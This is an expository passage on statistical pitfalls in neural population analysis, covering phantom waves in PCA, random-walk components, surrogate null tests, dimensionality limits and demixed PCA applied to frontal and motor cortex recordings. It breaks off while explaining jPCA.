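Principal component analysis can produce waves as a byproduct of the method, just as picking random groups of neurons can produce a sign of criticality. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth data, or one brief response shifted in time from neuron to neuron, yield components that look like oscillations even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, call such components hallucinations. They add that very different datasets can have similar components, which makes it hard to infer a component's meaning or origin.

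### Why smooth data yield waves

Each principal component, like any readout, has a time course. With a single condition, these time courses are the eigenvectors of the covariance across times, $\Sigma_T$. Suppose the covariance between two times depends only on how far apart they are, so that $(\Sigma_T)_{tt'} = c(t-t')$. Mathematicians call such a matrix Toeplitz. Multiplying it by a wave of frequency $\omega$ gives

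$$\sum_{t'} c(t-t')\,e^{i\omega t'} = e^{i\omega t}\sum_s c(s)\,e^{-i\omega s} = S(\omega)\,e^{i\omega t}.$$

Multiplying a wave of frequency $\omega$ by the covariance matrix only scales it by $S(\omega)$, the power of the data at that frequency, so the wave is an eigenvector with variance $S(\omega)$. This is exact only if the end of the recording connects smoothly to its beginning. In an ordinary window, the eigenvectors are still close to waves if the window is much longer than the correlations last. Smooth data have most of their power at low frequencies, so the slowest waves are the first components.

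Three time points are enough to show this. If each has variance 1, and the covariance is 0.8 between neighbours and 0.5 between the first and the last, subtracting each neuron's mean leaves two components. One has the time course $(1, 0, -1)$ and explains 83% of the variance, and the other has $(1, -2, 1)$ and explains 17%. The first is a ramp, or half a cycle of a cosine, and the second is a full cycle. Any Toeplitz covariance of three points gives these two shapes, and smoothness only makes the slower one explain more of the variance.

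The period of such a phantom wave depends on the length of the window. As a simple first check, an analyst can cut a smooth recording in half and see whether the period also halves, since a real oscillation would keep its period.

In a simulation published on a blog, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random series of 250 values, shifted each copy circularly by a random amount, and ran PCA. The components were sines and cosines. Random circular shifts make the covariance between two time points depend only on the time difference between them, so each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine of equal variance. The two trace a circle when plotted against each other.

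Climate researchers used to interpret pairs of sinusoids a quarter of a cycle apart as physical oscillations. They found these pairs with singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which applies PCA to delayed copies of a single series. Smooth noise can produce the same pairs, so *Monte Carlo SSA* tests for oscillations against coloured noise, which is random but autocorrelated. The effect also occurs in spatial data. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found periodic patterns when they applied PCA to human genetic data in 1994, and *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog essay, treats those patterns as what PCA produces from data that vary smoothly over space.

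### One response at different delays

The covariance need not be Toeplitz for the artifact to appear. Suppose every neuron has the same response $f$ and neuron $n$ has a delay $\tau_n$. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, expand the shifted response for small delays:

$$f(t-\tau_n) \approx f(t) - \tau_n f'(t) + \tfrac12\tau_n^2 f''(t).$$

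All neurons share the first term, so the first component resembles $f$. The neurons differ mainly in how much of $f'$ they contain, so the second component resembles the time derivative of the first. An analyst might report a sustained signal and a separate transient signal even though the population has only one response, whose timing varies across neurons.

For a Gaussian bump with Gaussian delays, the components have an exact form. If the bump has a standard deviation of 100 ms, the delays have one of 50 ms, and the window is long enough for the bump to start and finish, the first three components explain 89.9%, 9.1% and 0.9% of the variance. The first component is a slightly wider bump, and the second is exactly proportional to the derivative of the first. If the delays have the same standard deviation as the bump, the first three components explain 73%, 20% and 5%.

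A bump plotted against its own derivative traces a closed loop, which bears on the dispute over rotations in motor cortex.

### Random walks and training paths

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a few principal components capture most of the walk's variance, even in thousands of dimensions.

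When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps $n$, random steps are nearly at right angles to one another. The covariance across times therefore hardly depends on which steps the walk took. It is not Toeplitz, because the walk spreads out as it goes, but its inverse very nearly is, with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. The eigenvectors are again waves, $\cos(\pi k t/n)$ for $k = 1, 2, \dots$, and the eigenvalues of the inverse are

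$$2\Big[1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\Big] \approx \frac{\pi^2k^2}{n^2}.$$

The variance of each component is the reciprocal of this, so it falls as $1/k^2$. Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the total. The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7%, and the first twelve together explain 95%.

Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, in which each coordinate is a sinusoid. With $\theta = \pi t/n$, the first component follows $\cos\theta$ and the second follows $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The third follows $4\cos^3\theta - 3\cos\theta$, which gives an S-shaped curve against the first. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the gap between the predicted and simulated curves was generally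 narrower than the plotted lines.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the training of artificial networks because researchers had begun to plot the path of a network's parameters in its first two principal components and had noted that these held most of the variance. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and ran PCA on 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end of training. The paths looked almost identical to those of random walks, except that the first component had more variance than a random walk predicts, particularly at the end, as it does for a random walk with a steady drift. Because random walks also produce the curved path, it is no evidence about training, but the extra variance suggests that the network kept moving in a consistent direction. In a simpler linear model, by contrast, the variances beyond the first component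 had flattened by the middle of training, as they do for a random walk with a pull towards a central point.

The LessWrong forum essay *the purposeful drunkard* describes a misreading of this kind. Its author and Nina Panickssery were using a sampler, a program that explores a network's parameters by noisy steps, and saw a strange curve in the top two components. All their other measurements indicated that the sampler was unbiased, so they concluded that the bias must be hidden in some extra directions. The author later tried PCA on a plain random walk and recognised the curve.

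### Which surrogates reproduce the waves

Surrogates that keep the covariance across times reproduce the artifact, because the waves are eigenvectors of that covariance. Surrogate-T datasets are enough to do this. With one condition and many neurons, their components have nearly the same time courses and variances as the random walk's, so a test based on them would correctly find nothing unusual.

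Time shuffles give the wrong answer in one of two ways. Permuting the time points in the same order for every neuron removes the waves but leaves each component's share of the variance unchanged, so a test of how wave-like the components are gives a false positive. Permuting each neuron in its own order also removes the concentration of variance. For the walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component's share drops from 61% to about 0.2%. One reader of *the purposeful drunkard* proposed a permutation test that breaks the correlations in the data and compares the eigenvalues, but a random walk would come out as highly significant under such a test.

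Surrogate-T, however, cannot distinguish a real oscillation from a phantom one. If the neurons really do oscillate at 2 Hz, $\Sigma_T$ contains that rhythm and so do the surrogates. A null for that purpose has to keep the smoothness but leave out any peak in the power spectrum, as simple coloured noise does.

Onatski and Wang (2021) propose a different check for economic data in *Spurious Factor Analysis*. They warn that a few factors can seem to account for most of the drift in such data, and suggest always comparing an analysis of the levels with one of the differences between successive values. The differences of a random walk are its independent steps, so no component of them would stand out in the earlier example. The check works less well for firing rates, because the analyst's smoothing filter also makes neighbouring differences similar.

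### What an expected shape can still tell

Arches and waves can still be informative. Dyer and Kording note that PCA of natural images also produces waves, because images are smooth, and that this result led to some of the oldest theoretical insights into neural coding. The waves describe smooth signals efficiently even if they do not correspond to separate causes.

Even when smoothness alone would produce an arch, the point where the arch turns can carry information about how the rate of change varied. For a uniform random walk, the second component turns exactly halfway through. If the steps are twice as large in the first half as in the second, the turning point moves towards the period of faster change, to about 36% of the way through. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests that, in processes that develop in stages, the first component tends to track developmental progress and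 the second turns near the midpoint of development, even when that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof.

### How many dimensions smoothness allows

Researchers often report that the activity of hundreds of neurons occupies only a few dimensions, and smoothness can explain this too. A common measure of dimension is the participation ratio of the component variances, $D = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is also the formula for the effective number of patterns in a TME surrogate. $D$ equals $m$ when $m$ components share the variance equally. For a long random walk in very many dimensions, $D$ is 2.5.

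Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, describe an upper limit on dimension that they call neuronal task complexity. It measures the extent of the task in units of the distance over which activity stays correlated. Suppose the task varies along several parameters, such as time and reach direction. Let $L_k$ be the range of parameter $k$, let $\rho_k(s)$ be the correlation between population patterns a distance $s$ apart, and suppose the overall correlation is the product of the $\rho_k$. Apart from edge effects, the limit is then

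$$D \le \prod_k \frac{L_k}{\ell_k}, \qquad \ell_k = \int \rho_k(s)^2\,ds.$$

This way of measuring the correlation width $\ell_k$ follows *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026), which uses it only for time.

The limit follows from the covariance matrix. For time alone, $D$ is the squared trace of $\Sigma_T$ divided by the sum of its squared entries. Replacing the entries along each diagonal with their average keeps the trace and cannot increase the sum of squares, so it cannot lower $D$. The result is a Toeplitz matrix with dimension about $L/\ell$. A large population of independent neurons with that correlation over time reaches the limit, and further structure in the population can only lower the dimension.

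A reach lasts about 1 s and cortical activity stays correlated for about 100 ms, so time allows about 10 dimensions. If every neuron's rate is a cosine of reach direction, then $\rho(s) = \cos s$, the width is $\pi$ and the range is $2\pi$, so direction allows 2. This is correct because any such cosine is a weighted sum of one sine and one cosine. Time and direction together allow about 20 dimensions, whether the experimenter records 100 neurons or 10,000.

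Gao and Ganguli report that a small limit on dimension explains the low dimension of motor and premotor recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. They argue that recording more neurons would not raise the dimension of such data, but a richer task could. *How the brain might work* (2017) raises the more general concern that, because average activity seems to reach the limit, low-dimensional signals may be an artifact of overly simple tasks.

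The limit also gives "low" and "high" dimension a reference point, which they often lack. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which 128 components explained 86% of the shared variance. The original researchers took this as evidence of high dimension, but 128 is about 1% of the number of neurons, so one could equally call it low.

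### Random networks as a second baseline

Independent neurons are a weak baseline, so Zhao and colleagues calculated the dimension of activity in a randomly connected network. After they accounted for the short duration of real recordings, their prediction agreed with data from primate motor cortex, and more closely than the prediction for independent neurons did. Low dimension therefore doesn't imply specially organised wiring. But the agreement is also weak support for random wiring, because the predicted dimension is low for a wide range of network parameters when the recording window is only about ten correlation times long. Zhao and colleagues expect to learn more by comparing the orientation of the activity's fluctuations between behavioural contexts, because this comparison depends more strongly on the network.

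Longer recordings allow a comparison of the whole list of component variances, which often follows a power law: the $n$th largest variance is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that fewer components dominate. For the random walk it is 2. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, measured it in mice that sat or ran in darkness without a task. Their model is a linear network driven by noise,

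$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Ax + \text{noise},$$

with random connections $A$, scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is just below 1. Beyond 1, activity would grow without limit.

If $A$ is symmetric, meaning that each pair of neurons has equal connections in both directions, the exponent can be calculated from the eigenvalues of $A$. An eigenvalue $a$ gives a component with variance proportional to $1/(1-a)$. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow a semicircle distribution, so their density near the upper edge, $a=1$, is proportional to $\sqrt{1-a}$, and the number within $\varepsilon$ of the edge grows as $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. The $n$th largest eigenvalue therefore lies at a distance proportional to $n^{2/3}$ from the edge, and its component has variance proportional to $n^{-2/3}$. For non-symmetric connections, simulations gave an exponent of about 1.25.

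| Activity | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Random symmetric network | about 0.67 |
| Random non-symmetric network | about 1.25 |
| Mouse cortex (18 recordings) and brain-wide (3 recordings) | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| Hippocampal area CA1 (8 recordings) | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Shuffling each neuron's activity in time substantially lowered the exponents for cortex and for the whole brain, so those exponents depend on coordination between neurons. It hardly changed the exponents for CA1, which are about what uncoordinated neurons would give. Such a comparison is fair only if the shuffle preserves each neuron's slow fluctuations, as a circular shift does, because slow drift alone produces nonsense correlations.

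The match with the symmetric network depends partly on how the exponent is estimated. Earlier estimates for spontaneous activity were 1 to 1.2, in the middle of the model's range. Pachitariu and colleagues used a faster calcium sensor and a new estimator, and their simulations indicate that the old estimator was biased upwards. The exponent also depends on time resolution. The theory in *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* (Hu and Sompolinsky, 2022) implies an exponent of 4/3 for activity summed over very long windows. With that exponent, half the variance of 10,000 neurons lies in 3 components, compared with about 1,500 for an exponent of 2/3.

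A single exponent also leaves much of the network's structure undetermined. Partly symmetric networks can produce any exponent between the two extremes, and in simulations the exponent stayed at about 2/3 when connections were sparse, clustered or mostly local. The stronger evidence for symmetry is that the spontaneous recordings showed almost no rotation, whereas random non-symmetric networks produce a lot of it.

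Pachitariu and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity reflects something like the initial state of an untrained artificial network. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee objected that an adult brain is more like a trained network. Pachitariu and colleagues replied with three possible explanations: the mice had not yet learned tasks that require persistent activity, a different part of the dynamics switches on during a task, or learning changes only the connections into and out of the network. Recordings that follow the same neurons while an animal learns a memory task could help decide between them.

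## Tests of coding in frontal cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham tested two published findings with their surrogates, one from prefrontal cortex and one from motor cortex. In the prefrontal experiment, a monkey felt a vibration on its fingertip, felt another 3 seconds later, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. There were 12 conditions, one for each combination of the first vibration's six possible frequencies and the monkey's two possible decisions. The recordings contained 571 neurons from one monkey and 217 from the other.

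Many neurons in this task respond to both the first frequency and the decision, but readouts of the population can separate the two. Demixed PCA (dPCA) finds such readouts, and Kobak and colleagues introduced its current form using recordings from the same task. In their analysis, the average of the neurons significantly tuned to the stimulus and the average of those significantly tuned to the decision together explain only 23% of the variance. The first six principal components explain 69%, but PCA does not use task information, so a single component can mix stimulus and decision.

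### How dPCA separates task variables

dPCA starts by splitting each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 or 14 spikes per second after a low first frequency, depending on the decision, and at 20 or 32 after a high one. Its mean rate is 19. The stimulus moves the rate by 7 in either direction and the decision moves it by 4. A remainder of 2 depends on the combination, so that for example 32 = 19 + 7 + 4 + 2. Doing this for every neuron at every time point splits the data matrix $X$, which has one row per neuron, into

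$$X = X_t + X_{st} + X_{dt} + X_{sdt} + X_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first term varies only with time. The next three represent the effects of the stimulus, the decision and their interaction, each of which may change over time.

Ordinary PCA looks for a matrix of readouts $D$ that minimises $\lVert X - D^\top D X\rVert^2$, using the same weights to compress the data and to reconstruct them. dPCA instead reconstructs each average separately, and allows the weights for reconstruction, $F$, to differ from the readouts:

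$$L = \sum_\phi \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ runs over the terms above other than noise. This has an exact solution. For each term, the program

1. finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts $X_\phi$ from $X$ by linear regression,
2. runs PCA on the predictions $AX$ and keeps the leading directions as the columns of $F_\phi$,
3. sets $D_\phi = F_\phi^\top A$, whose rows are the readouts.

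With hundreds of neurons and few conditions, the regression can fit almost anything, so Kobak and colleagues penalise large weights and choose the penalty's size by cross-validation. But because the fit uses the task labels, it will still return a "stimulus" readout and a "decision" readout for almost any dataset, including a surrogate.

### The stimulus and decision readouts

Elsayed and Cunningham generated 200 surrogates of each kind and compared how much variance the readouts captured in the surrogates and in the recording. The decision readout exceeded every null, including surrogate-TNC, which keeps the means and covariances across times, neurons and conditions. Its largest $P$ was 0.015, so only two or three of the 200 surrogates matched or exceeded the recording. The stimulus readout exceeded the surrogates that keep fewer features, but not surrogate-TNC, for which $P$ ranged from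 0.28 to 0.72.

The stimulus readout exceeded surrogate-TN but not surrogate-TNC, so the similarity of responses across conditions is enough to explain it. If most neurons respond similarly to similar frequencies, some weighted sum of their responses will follow the frequency.

The decision also contributes to the similarity between conditions, so it is less obvious why the same argument fails for the decision. Let $d$ be a profile across the 12 conditions with the value $+1/\sqrt{12}$ for one decision and $-1/\sqrt{12}$ for the other. The variance due to the decision, summed over all neurons and times, is $d^\top\Sigma_C\,d$. Surrogate-TNC datasets keep $\Sigma_C$, so they contain about as much decision and stimulus variance as the recording.

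The primary features do not determine how that variance is arranged. Suppose the decision accounts for 10% of the total variance. If the same neurons carry the decision signal with the same relative weights throughout the trial, one readout can capture nearly all of that 10%, but if the signal is spread evenly over 20 different weightings, each captures only 0.5%. In a surrogate, the arrangement is random within the limits set by $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_N$. The two results probably differ because the decision signal was more concentrated than in the surrogates and the stimulus signal was not. The decision signal would be concentrated in this way if it built up in a fixed set of neurons until the monkey pressed the button.

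### Value and choice in orbitofrontal cortex

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* tested readouts in a part of frontal cortex that researchers associate with judging rewards. Two macaques saw offers of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. A monkey accepted an offer by keeping its gaze on a point for 4 seconds (6.5 for the second monkey) and rejected it by looking away. The study recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in the other. Most units were small groups of neurons whose spikes could not be told apart.

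For each unit, the study regressed the averaged response on three variables: the size of the offer, the choice, and the expected reward, which is the offer if the monkey accepts and zero otherwise. The weights of all units for one variable form that variable's readout. The study fitted the offer readout to the half second when the offer was on the screen and the other two to the period of work that followed, and kept all three orthogonal.

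To judge these readouts, the study compared them with 10,000 random directions. Choosing random directions evenly would make the test too easy. Correlated neurons confine most of the activity to a few directions, and an evenly chosen direction will usually miss them. The study therefore drew its directions from the covariance of the data,

$$\hat v = \frac{U\sqrt{S}\,z}{\lVert U\sqrt{S}\,z\rVert},$$

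where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance across neurons, $S$ holds its eigenvalues, and $z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Directions with more activity come up more often.

For the earlier pair of neurons with equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, a direction chosen uniformly at random captures 50% of the variance on average, while one drawn from the covariance captures 90%. In a large population, these averages are about $1/N$ and $1/D$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $D$ is the participation ratio. For 342 units with a participation ratio of 10, they are 0.3% and roughly 10%, so the choice of null changes the benchmark more than thirtyfold.

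The statistic was the share of variance across conditions that a readout captured, multiplied by the squared correlation between the readout and its variable. Each readout scored higher than the random directions during the part of the trial when its variable was relevant. The offer readout distinguished the offers as soon as they appeared, but no longer did by 1.5 seconds. The expected-reward readout distinguished expected rewards from about half a second, but only on trials where the monkey accepted. The choice readout separated accepted from rejected offers from around 2 seconds, after most rejections had happened, so it reflected the choice rather than predicting it.

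The random directions are still a lenient comparison in one respect, because the study fitted its readouts to the task variables but not the random directions. With hundreds of units and only eight or nine usable conditions, a fitted direction would beat most unfitted ones over the period used for the fit, even if the variable had little effect on the neurons. Better evidence comes from a condition left out of the fit. On some trials, a single purple icon replaced the usual eight yellow ones and was worth the same eight drops. The readouts responded to the value of this offer and not to its appearance.

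The study also asked whether the coding of each variable was stable. It fitted a separate readout in every 200 ms bin and measured the angle between the readouts of any two bins,

$$\theta_{ij} = \arccos\lvert\beta_i^\top\beta_j\rvert,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the readout for bin $i$, scaled to unit length. An angle of 0° means that the units contribute in the same proportions at both times, and 90° means that the two readouts are unrelated. For each readout, a fitting procedure then marked out the period over which it remained similar. The null distribution came from the study's maximum entropy surrogates, which keep the covariances across times and neurons but do not encode the task.

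By this test, the offer had one stable readout for about half a second while it was visible, then a quite different and weaker one for about 3 seconds. The readout for choice was stable from around 1.5 seconds to the end of the trial. The result for expected reward was clear in one monkey and ambiguous in the other. A downstream area with fixed weights could therefore read out the offer early in the trial and be largely unaffected by the later signal about it.

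Two choices in this test favour a finding of stability. First, the study located the stable periods in the real data and measured the surrogates over those same periods, without searching each surrogate for its own. Second, the surrogates did not keep $\Sigma_C$, which would have made the null harder to beat. In a maximum entropy surrogate with all three covariances, the condition profiles with the most variance also change most slowly, so a strongly coded variable would be fairly stable by default. Some of the stability in orbitofrontal cortex could therefore come from strong tuning.

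### A signal common to every reach

dPCA can also look for activity that does not depend on the condition. In *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, two monkeys reached to targets on a screen, often around virtual barriers, while electrodes recorded from motor and premotor cortex. There were six datasets with 116 to 213 neurons or small groups of neurons each. Five had 27 kinds of reach and one had 108. In every dataset, the largest component was nearly the same for all reaches, with 89% to 98% of its variance depending only on time. All such components together made up 49% to 77% of the variance that dPCA captured. The largest one changed abruptly about 150 ms before the arm moved, and the moment of that change on a single trial predicted most of the variation in reaction time.

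To check whether dPCA would find such a component in any smooth data, the study built 1,000 phase-randomized surrogates for each dataset. It measured how strongly each neuron's activity varied at each frequency, averaged this over reaches, and gave every reach its own random phases. No component in any surrogate had more than 18% condition-invariant variance.

The surrogates' low scores are expected if their responses to the $C$ conditions are independent, because averaging over the conditions then leaves $1/C$ of the variance, or 3.7% for 27 reaches. dPCA looks for components with a larger share, and the largest share it found in the surrogates was 18%. Real neurons predictably score higher, because many of them visibly raise or lower their rates before every reach, and random phases remove this shared response from each neuron. The control therefore rules out little besides smoothness as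 an explanation.

A second control tested whether the condition-invariant signal arises because firing rates cannot be negative. The study removed the condition-invariant components from the data and set any negative rates to zero. In the largest remaining component, condition-invariant variance averaged 6% and never exceeded 21%, so the limit at zero does not create the signal.

The third control was the closest to the real data. Responses to different reaches might have the same shape but different sizes, which would make them condition-correlated rather than condition-invariant. The surrogates kept the original responses and added a second version of each condition-invariant component, with the same time course $g(t)$ but a random size $k_c$ for each reach. Single neurons in the surrogates looked much like the recorded ones, but no component had more than 50% condition-invariant variance.

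This control is weaker than it appears, because it made the sizes vary so much. The random sizes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Together with the original component, they give a total size of $s_c = 1 + k_c$, which is negative for about one reach in six. If a component is $s_c\,g(t)$ and $g$ averages to zero over time, its condition-invariant share is

$$\frac{\big(\frac1C\sum_c s_c\big)^2}{\frac1C\sum_c s_c^2}.$$

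Sizes with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 give a share of about 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so the surrogates were bound to score far below the data. Sizes spread evenly between 1 and 2 would give a share of 96%, even though the largest response would be twice the smallest. The recorded average of 94% for the largest component is therefore not enough by itself to establish that the signal has the same size for every reach.

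The study's comparisons with other real signals are more convincing on this point. Peak hand speed varied about twofold between reaches, but it was uncorrelated with the peak of the neural signal in one monkey and negatively correlated with it in the other. Activity in 9 to 11 recorded arm and shoulder muscles also rose overall before a reach, but its most condition-invariant components were only 50% to 75% condition-invariant and captured modest amounts of variance. Finding the neural signal also did not require dPCA. Ordinary PCA, which ignores the labels, found a first component that was on average only 5° away from the one dPCA found.

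### A component that follows the evidence

In *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets. They had to guess which target would end up with more tokens, and could answer before all the tokens had jumped. The evidence at any moment can be expressed as an exact probability. For example, if four of the first five tokens have gone right, the right target wins as long as no more than six of the remaining ten go left, which has a probability of 83%.

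The study applied PCA to 637 neurons from premotor, motor and prefrontal cortex and from the globus pallidus, a deeper structure involved in movement. The input was only four averages, one for each combination of choice (left or right) and task version (slow or fast). Each average combined trials with easy, ambiguous and misleading sequences of tokens. When the study projected each type of trial separately, the second component still rose and fell with the evidence (correlation 0.92) until the monkey committed to a choice.

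The best of ten components from a TME surrogate correlated with the evidence at 0.53 on average (standard deviation 0.16). Simple features of the data can produce a component that follows the evidence moderately well, so a published correlation of 0.5 would have meant very little here. None of the 100 surrogates reached 0.92 ($P < 0.01$).

According to the study, the correlation is high only if each neuron's preference for one of the choices is consistently related to its response to the evidence beforehand. A neuron that fires more when the monkey chooses left must also tend to fire more while the tokens favour the left. TME surrogates lack this relationship, except to the extent that smoothness produces it.

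In prefrontal cortex the same component followed the evidence, while in the globus pallidus it showed no relation to the evidence until the decision. The surrogate test pooled all the areas, so it did not test this difference. But the results were similar with only 35 cells from each area, so the smaller samples from the globus pallidus do not seem to explain the difference.

### Groups of neurons or random mixtures

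Readouts can separate task variables whether each neuron carries a random mixture of them or specialises in one. To tell which, researchers describe each neuron by a vector, such as its regression weights for the task variables, and look at how the vectors are distributed. The vectors form clumps along a few directions if the neurons are specialised, and a cloud without clumps if the mixing is random.

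Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland tested this in rat parietal cortex with an index they called PAIRS, for projection angle index of response similarity. It measures the angle between each neuron's vector and its nearest neighbours, and compares the typical angle with the one for random vectors:

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\tilde\theta_{\text{random}} - \tilde\theta_{\text{data}}}{\tilde\theta_{\text{random}}},$$

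where the tilde denotes a median. Clumps make the angles in the data small and the index positive. With random mixing it is close to zero, as it was in the parietal recordings.

The result depends on how the analyst draws the random vectors. A round Gaussian cloud has no preferred direction, but real populations usually respond more strongly to some variables than to others. Suppose 100 neurons have Gaussian weights for two variables, without any clumps, and the standard deviation is three times as large for the first variable as for the second. Most vectors then point roughly along the first axis, and the median angle to the nearest neighbour is about 0.85°, compared with 1.25° for a round cloud. PAIRS is then 0.32, which looks like clustering.

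Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* by comparing their neurons with a Gaussian cloud that had the same covariance as the data. This elliptical version of the test gives an index of zero on average in the example above. The orbitofrontal study makes the same change when it replaces evenly chosen directions with directions drawn from the covariance. Hirokawa and colleagues still found clustering in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. They sorted the neurons into groups, each with a response profile that matched one variable of a decision model, such as the animal's confidence.

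Rejecting the elliptical null does not necessarily mean that neurons fall into separate types. If most neurons have one large weight and several small ones, their vectors will gather near the axes even when every intermediate mixture also occurs. Differences in overall response strength alone would not lead to rejection, because the length of a vector does not affect its angle.

The orbitofrontal study in macaques reached the opposite conclusion from Hirokawa and colleagues. If neurons were specialised, each variable would have a few large weights and many close to zero, but the distributions of weights did not differ significantly from a Gaussian. Units encoded two or more variables about as often as expected if each variable's weights were assigned independently. Much of this evidence comes from tests that found no difference, and those results are weaker for the monkey with only 68 units.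 Recording several neurons as one unit could also have made selectivity appear mixed when it was not, but the study found mixed selectivity in single neurons too.

Noise is another source of false mixing. If two variables had identical weights across the population, errors in estimating them would make the two sets of weights look different. The study therefore calculated the correlation to expect in that case,

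$$\lvert \hat r_{AB}\rvert = \sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}},$$

where $r_{AA}$ is the correlation between repeated estimates of the weights for variable $A$, and $r_{BB}$ is the same for $B$. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, identical weights would show a correlation of only 0.63. The measured correlations between variables were significantly lower than this benchmark, so the population carries separate information about them. The repeated estimates came from resampling the same trials, however, which inflates the reliabilities and makes the benchmark somewhat too easy to stay below.

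Some of the disagreement over orbitofrontal cortex may come from methods of classification. According to the macaque study, several earlier reports of specialised neurons fitted each variable separately and then compared the fits. Assigning every neuron to its best-fitting variable will sort any population into categories, even one whose response profiles form a perfectly round cloud. Fitting all the variables in one regression can reveal neurons that carry several. This difference in method does not explain the result of Hirokawa and colleagues, who grouped neurons by their response profiles without first choosing a model. Their study also differs from the macaque study in species and task.

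The study of tokens used a different method to look for groups. It described each cell by its weights on the first 11 principal components, fitted mixtures of one to six Gaussians, and chose the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This selected two Gaussians each for premotor and motor cortex, and one for each of the other areas. The study concluded that the properties of cells vary continuously within each area. That conclusion is reasonable for the motor areas too, because two overlapping Gaussians can describe a single irregular cloud. The method also recovered the true groups in artificial populations that had them.

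The samples from the other areas were too small to support firm conclusions. An unrestricted Gaussian in 11 dimensions has 77 parameters, and the study had 53 prefrontal cells. A second Gaussian would have to improve the fit a great deal to justify its extra parameters, and the study includes the caveat that more cells might have revealed more structure.

Whether neurons form groups seems to depend on which neurons the analyst pools. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex during one task. Within single regions, groups of neurons with similar selectivity were rare and confined to primary sensory areas. Across the whole cortex, neurons did form groups, which followed the division into regions. The tokens data show how this can happen. Prefrontal cells differed mainly in how strongly they followed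 the evidence, while cells in the inner part of the globus pallidus differed mainly in how they reflected the pressure to decide quickly. The cells in each area formed one continuous cloud, and the two clouds were nearly at right angles.

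## Tests of rotational dynamics in motor cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham's other test concerned the rotation of motor cortex activity during reaching. Churchland and colleagues had found this rotation in nine datasets from four monkeys and took it as evidence about what motor cortex does. An older view treats each neuron's firing as a representation of the movement, for example of the hand's velocity. Churchland and colleagues proposed instead that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the population's current activity largely determines how that activity will change:

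$$\dot{\mathbf r}(t) = f(\mathbf r(t)) + \mathbf u(t).$$

Here $\mathbf r$ lists the firing rates of all neurons, the dot means rate of change, and $\mathbf u$ is input from elsewhere. While the monkey waits for the signal to move, preparatory activity sets the starting state. The activity during the reach then follows from $f$, which is the same for every reach. A neuron's tuning to direction is only a side effect of these dynamics.

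Rotations matter to this proposal because oscillations are convenient for building muscle commands. In one dataset, Churchland and colleagues reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, by adding a 2.8 Hz oscillation to a 0.3 Hz one. The frequencies were the same for all reaches, while the oscillations' amplitudes and phases and a constant offset varied. Across datasets, such fits had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the recorded muscle activity. These fits make the scheme plausible, but they are weak evidence that the brain uses it, because each one matched a short, smooth curve using five adjustable numbers.

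Comparing fast and slow reaches is a stronger test of whether neurons represent velocity. If they do, their activity should unfold faster during faster reaches. In the two monkeys that made both kinds of reach, the rotation was slightly slower for fast reaches, at 8.8 radians per second compared with 9.8 in one monkey and 12.2 compared with 13.5 in the other. The size of the rotation changed with reach speed instead.

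### How jPCA finds a rotation

jPCA looks for readouts in which the population state circles in the same direction for every reach. Churchland and colleagues applied it to 200 ms of activity, sampled every 10 ms, from just before the rapid change that precedes movement.

1. Scale each neuron's rates so that the most active cells do not dominate.
2. At every time point, subtract each neuron's average over all reaches.
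3. Run PCA and keep the six leading components, so that the state $\mathbf x(t,c)$ at time $t$ in reach $c$ is a list of six numbers.
4. Compute the change $\dot{\mathbf x}$ from each sample to the next.
5. Find the matrix $M$ that best predicts the change from the state, allowing only rotations.
6. Project the data onto the plane in which $M$ rotates fastest.

The restriction in step 5 is that $M$ must be skew-symmetric:

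$$\dot{\mathbf x} = M\mathbf x, \qquad M^\top = -M.$$

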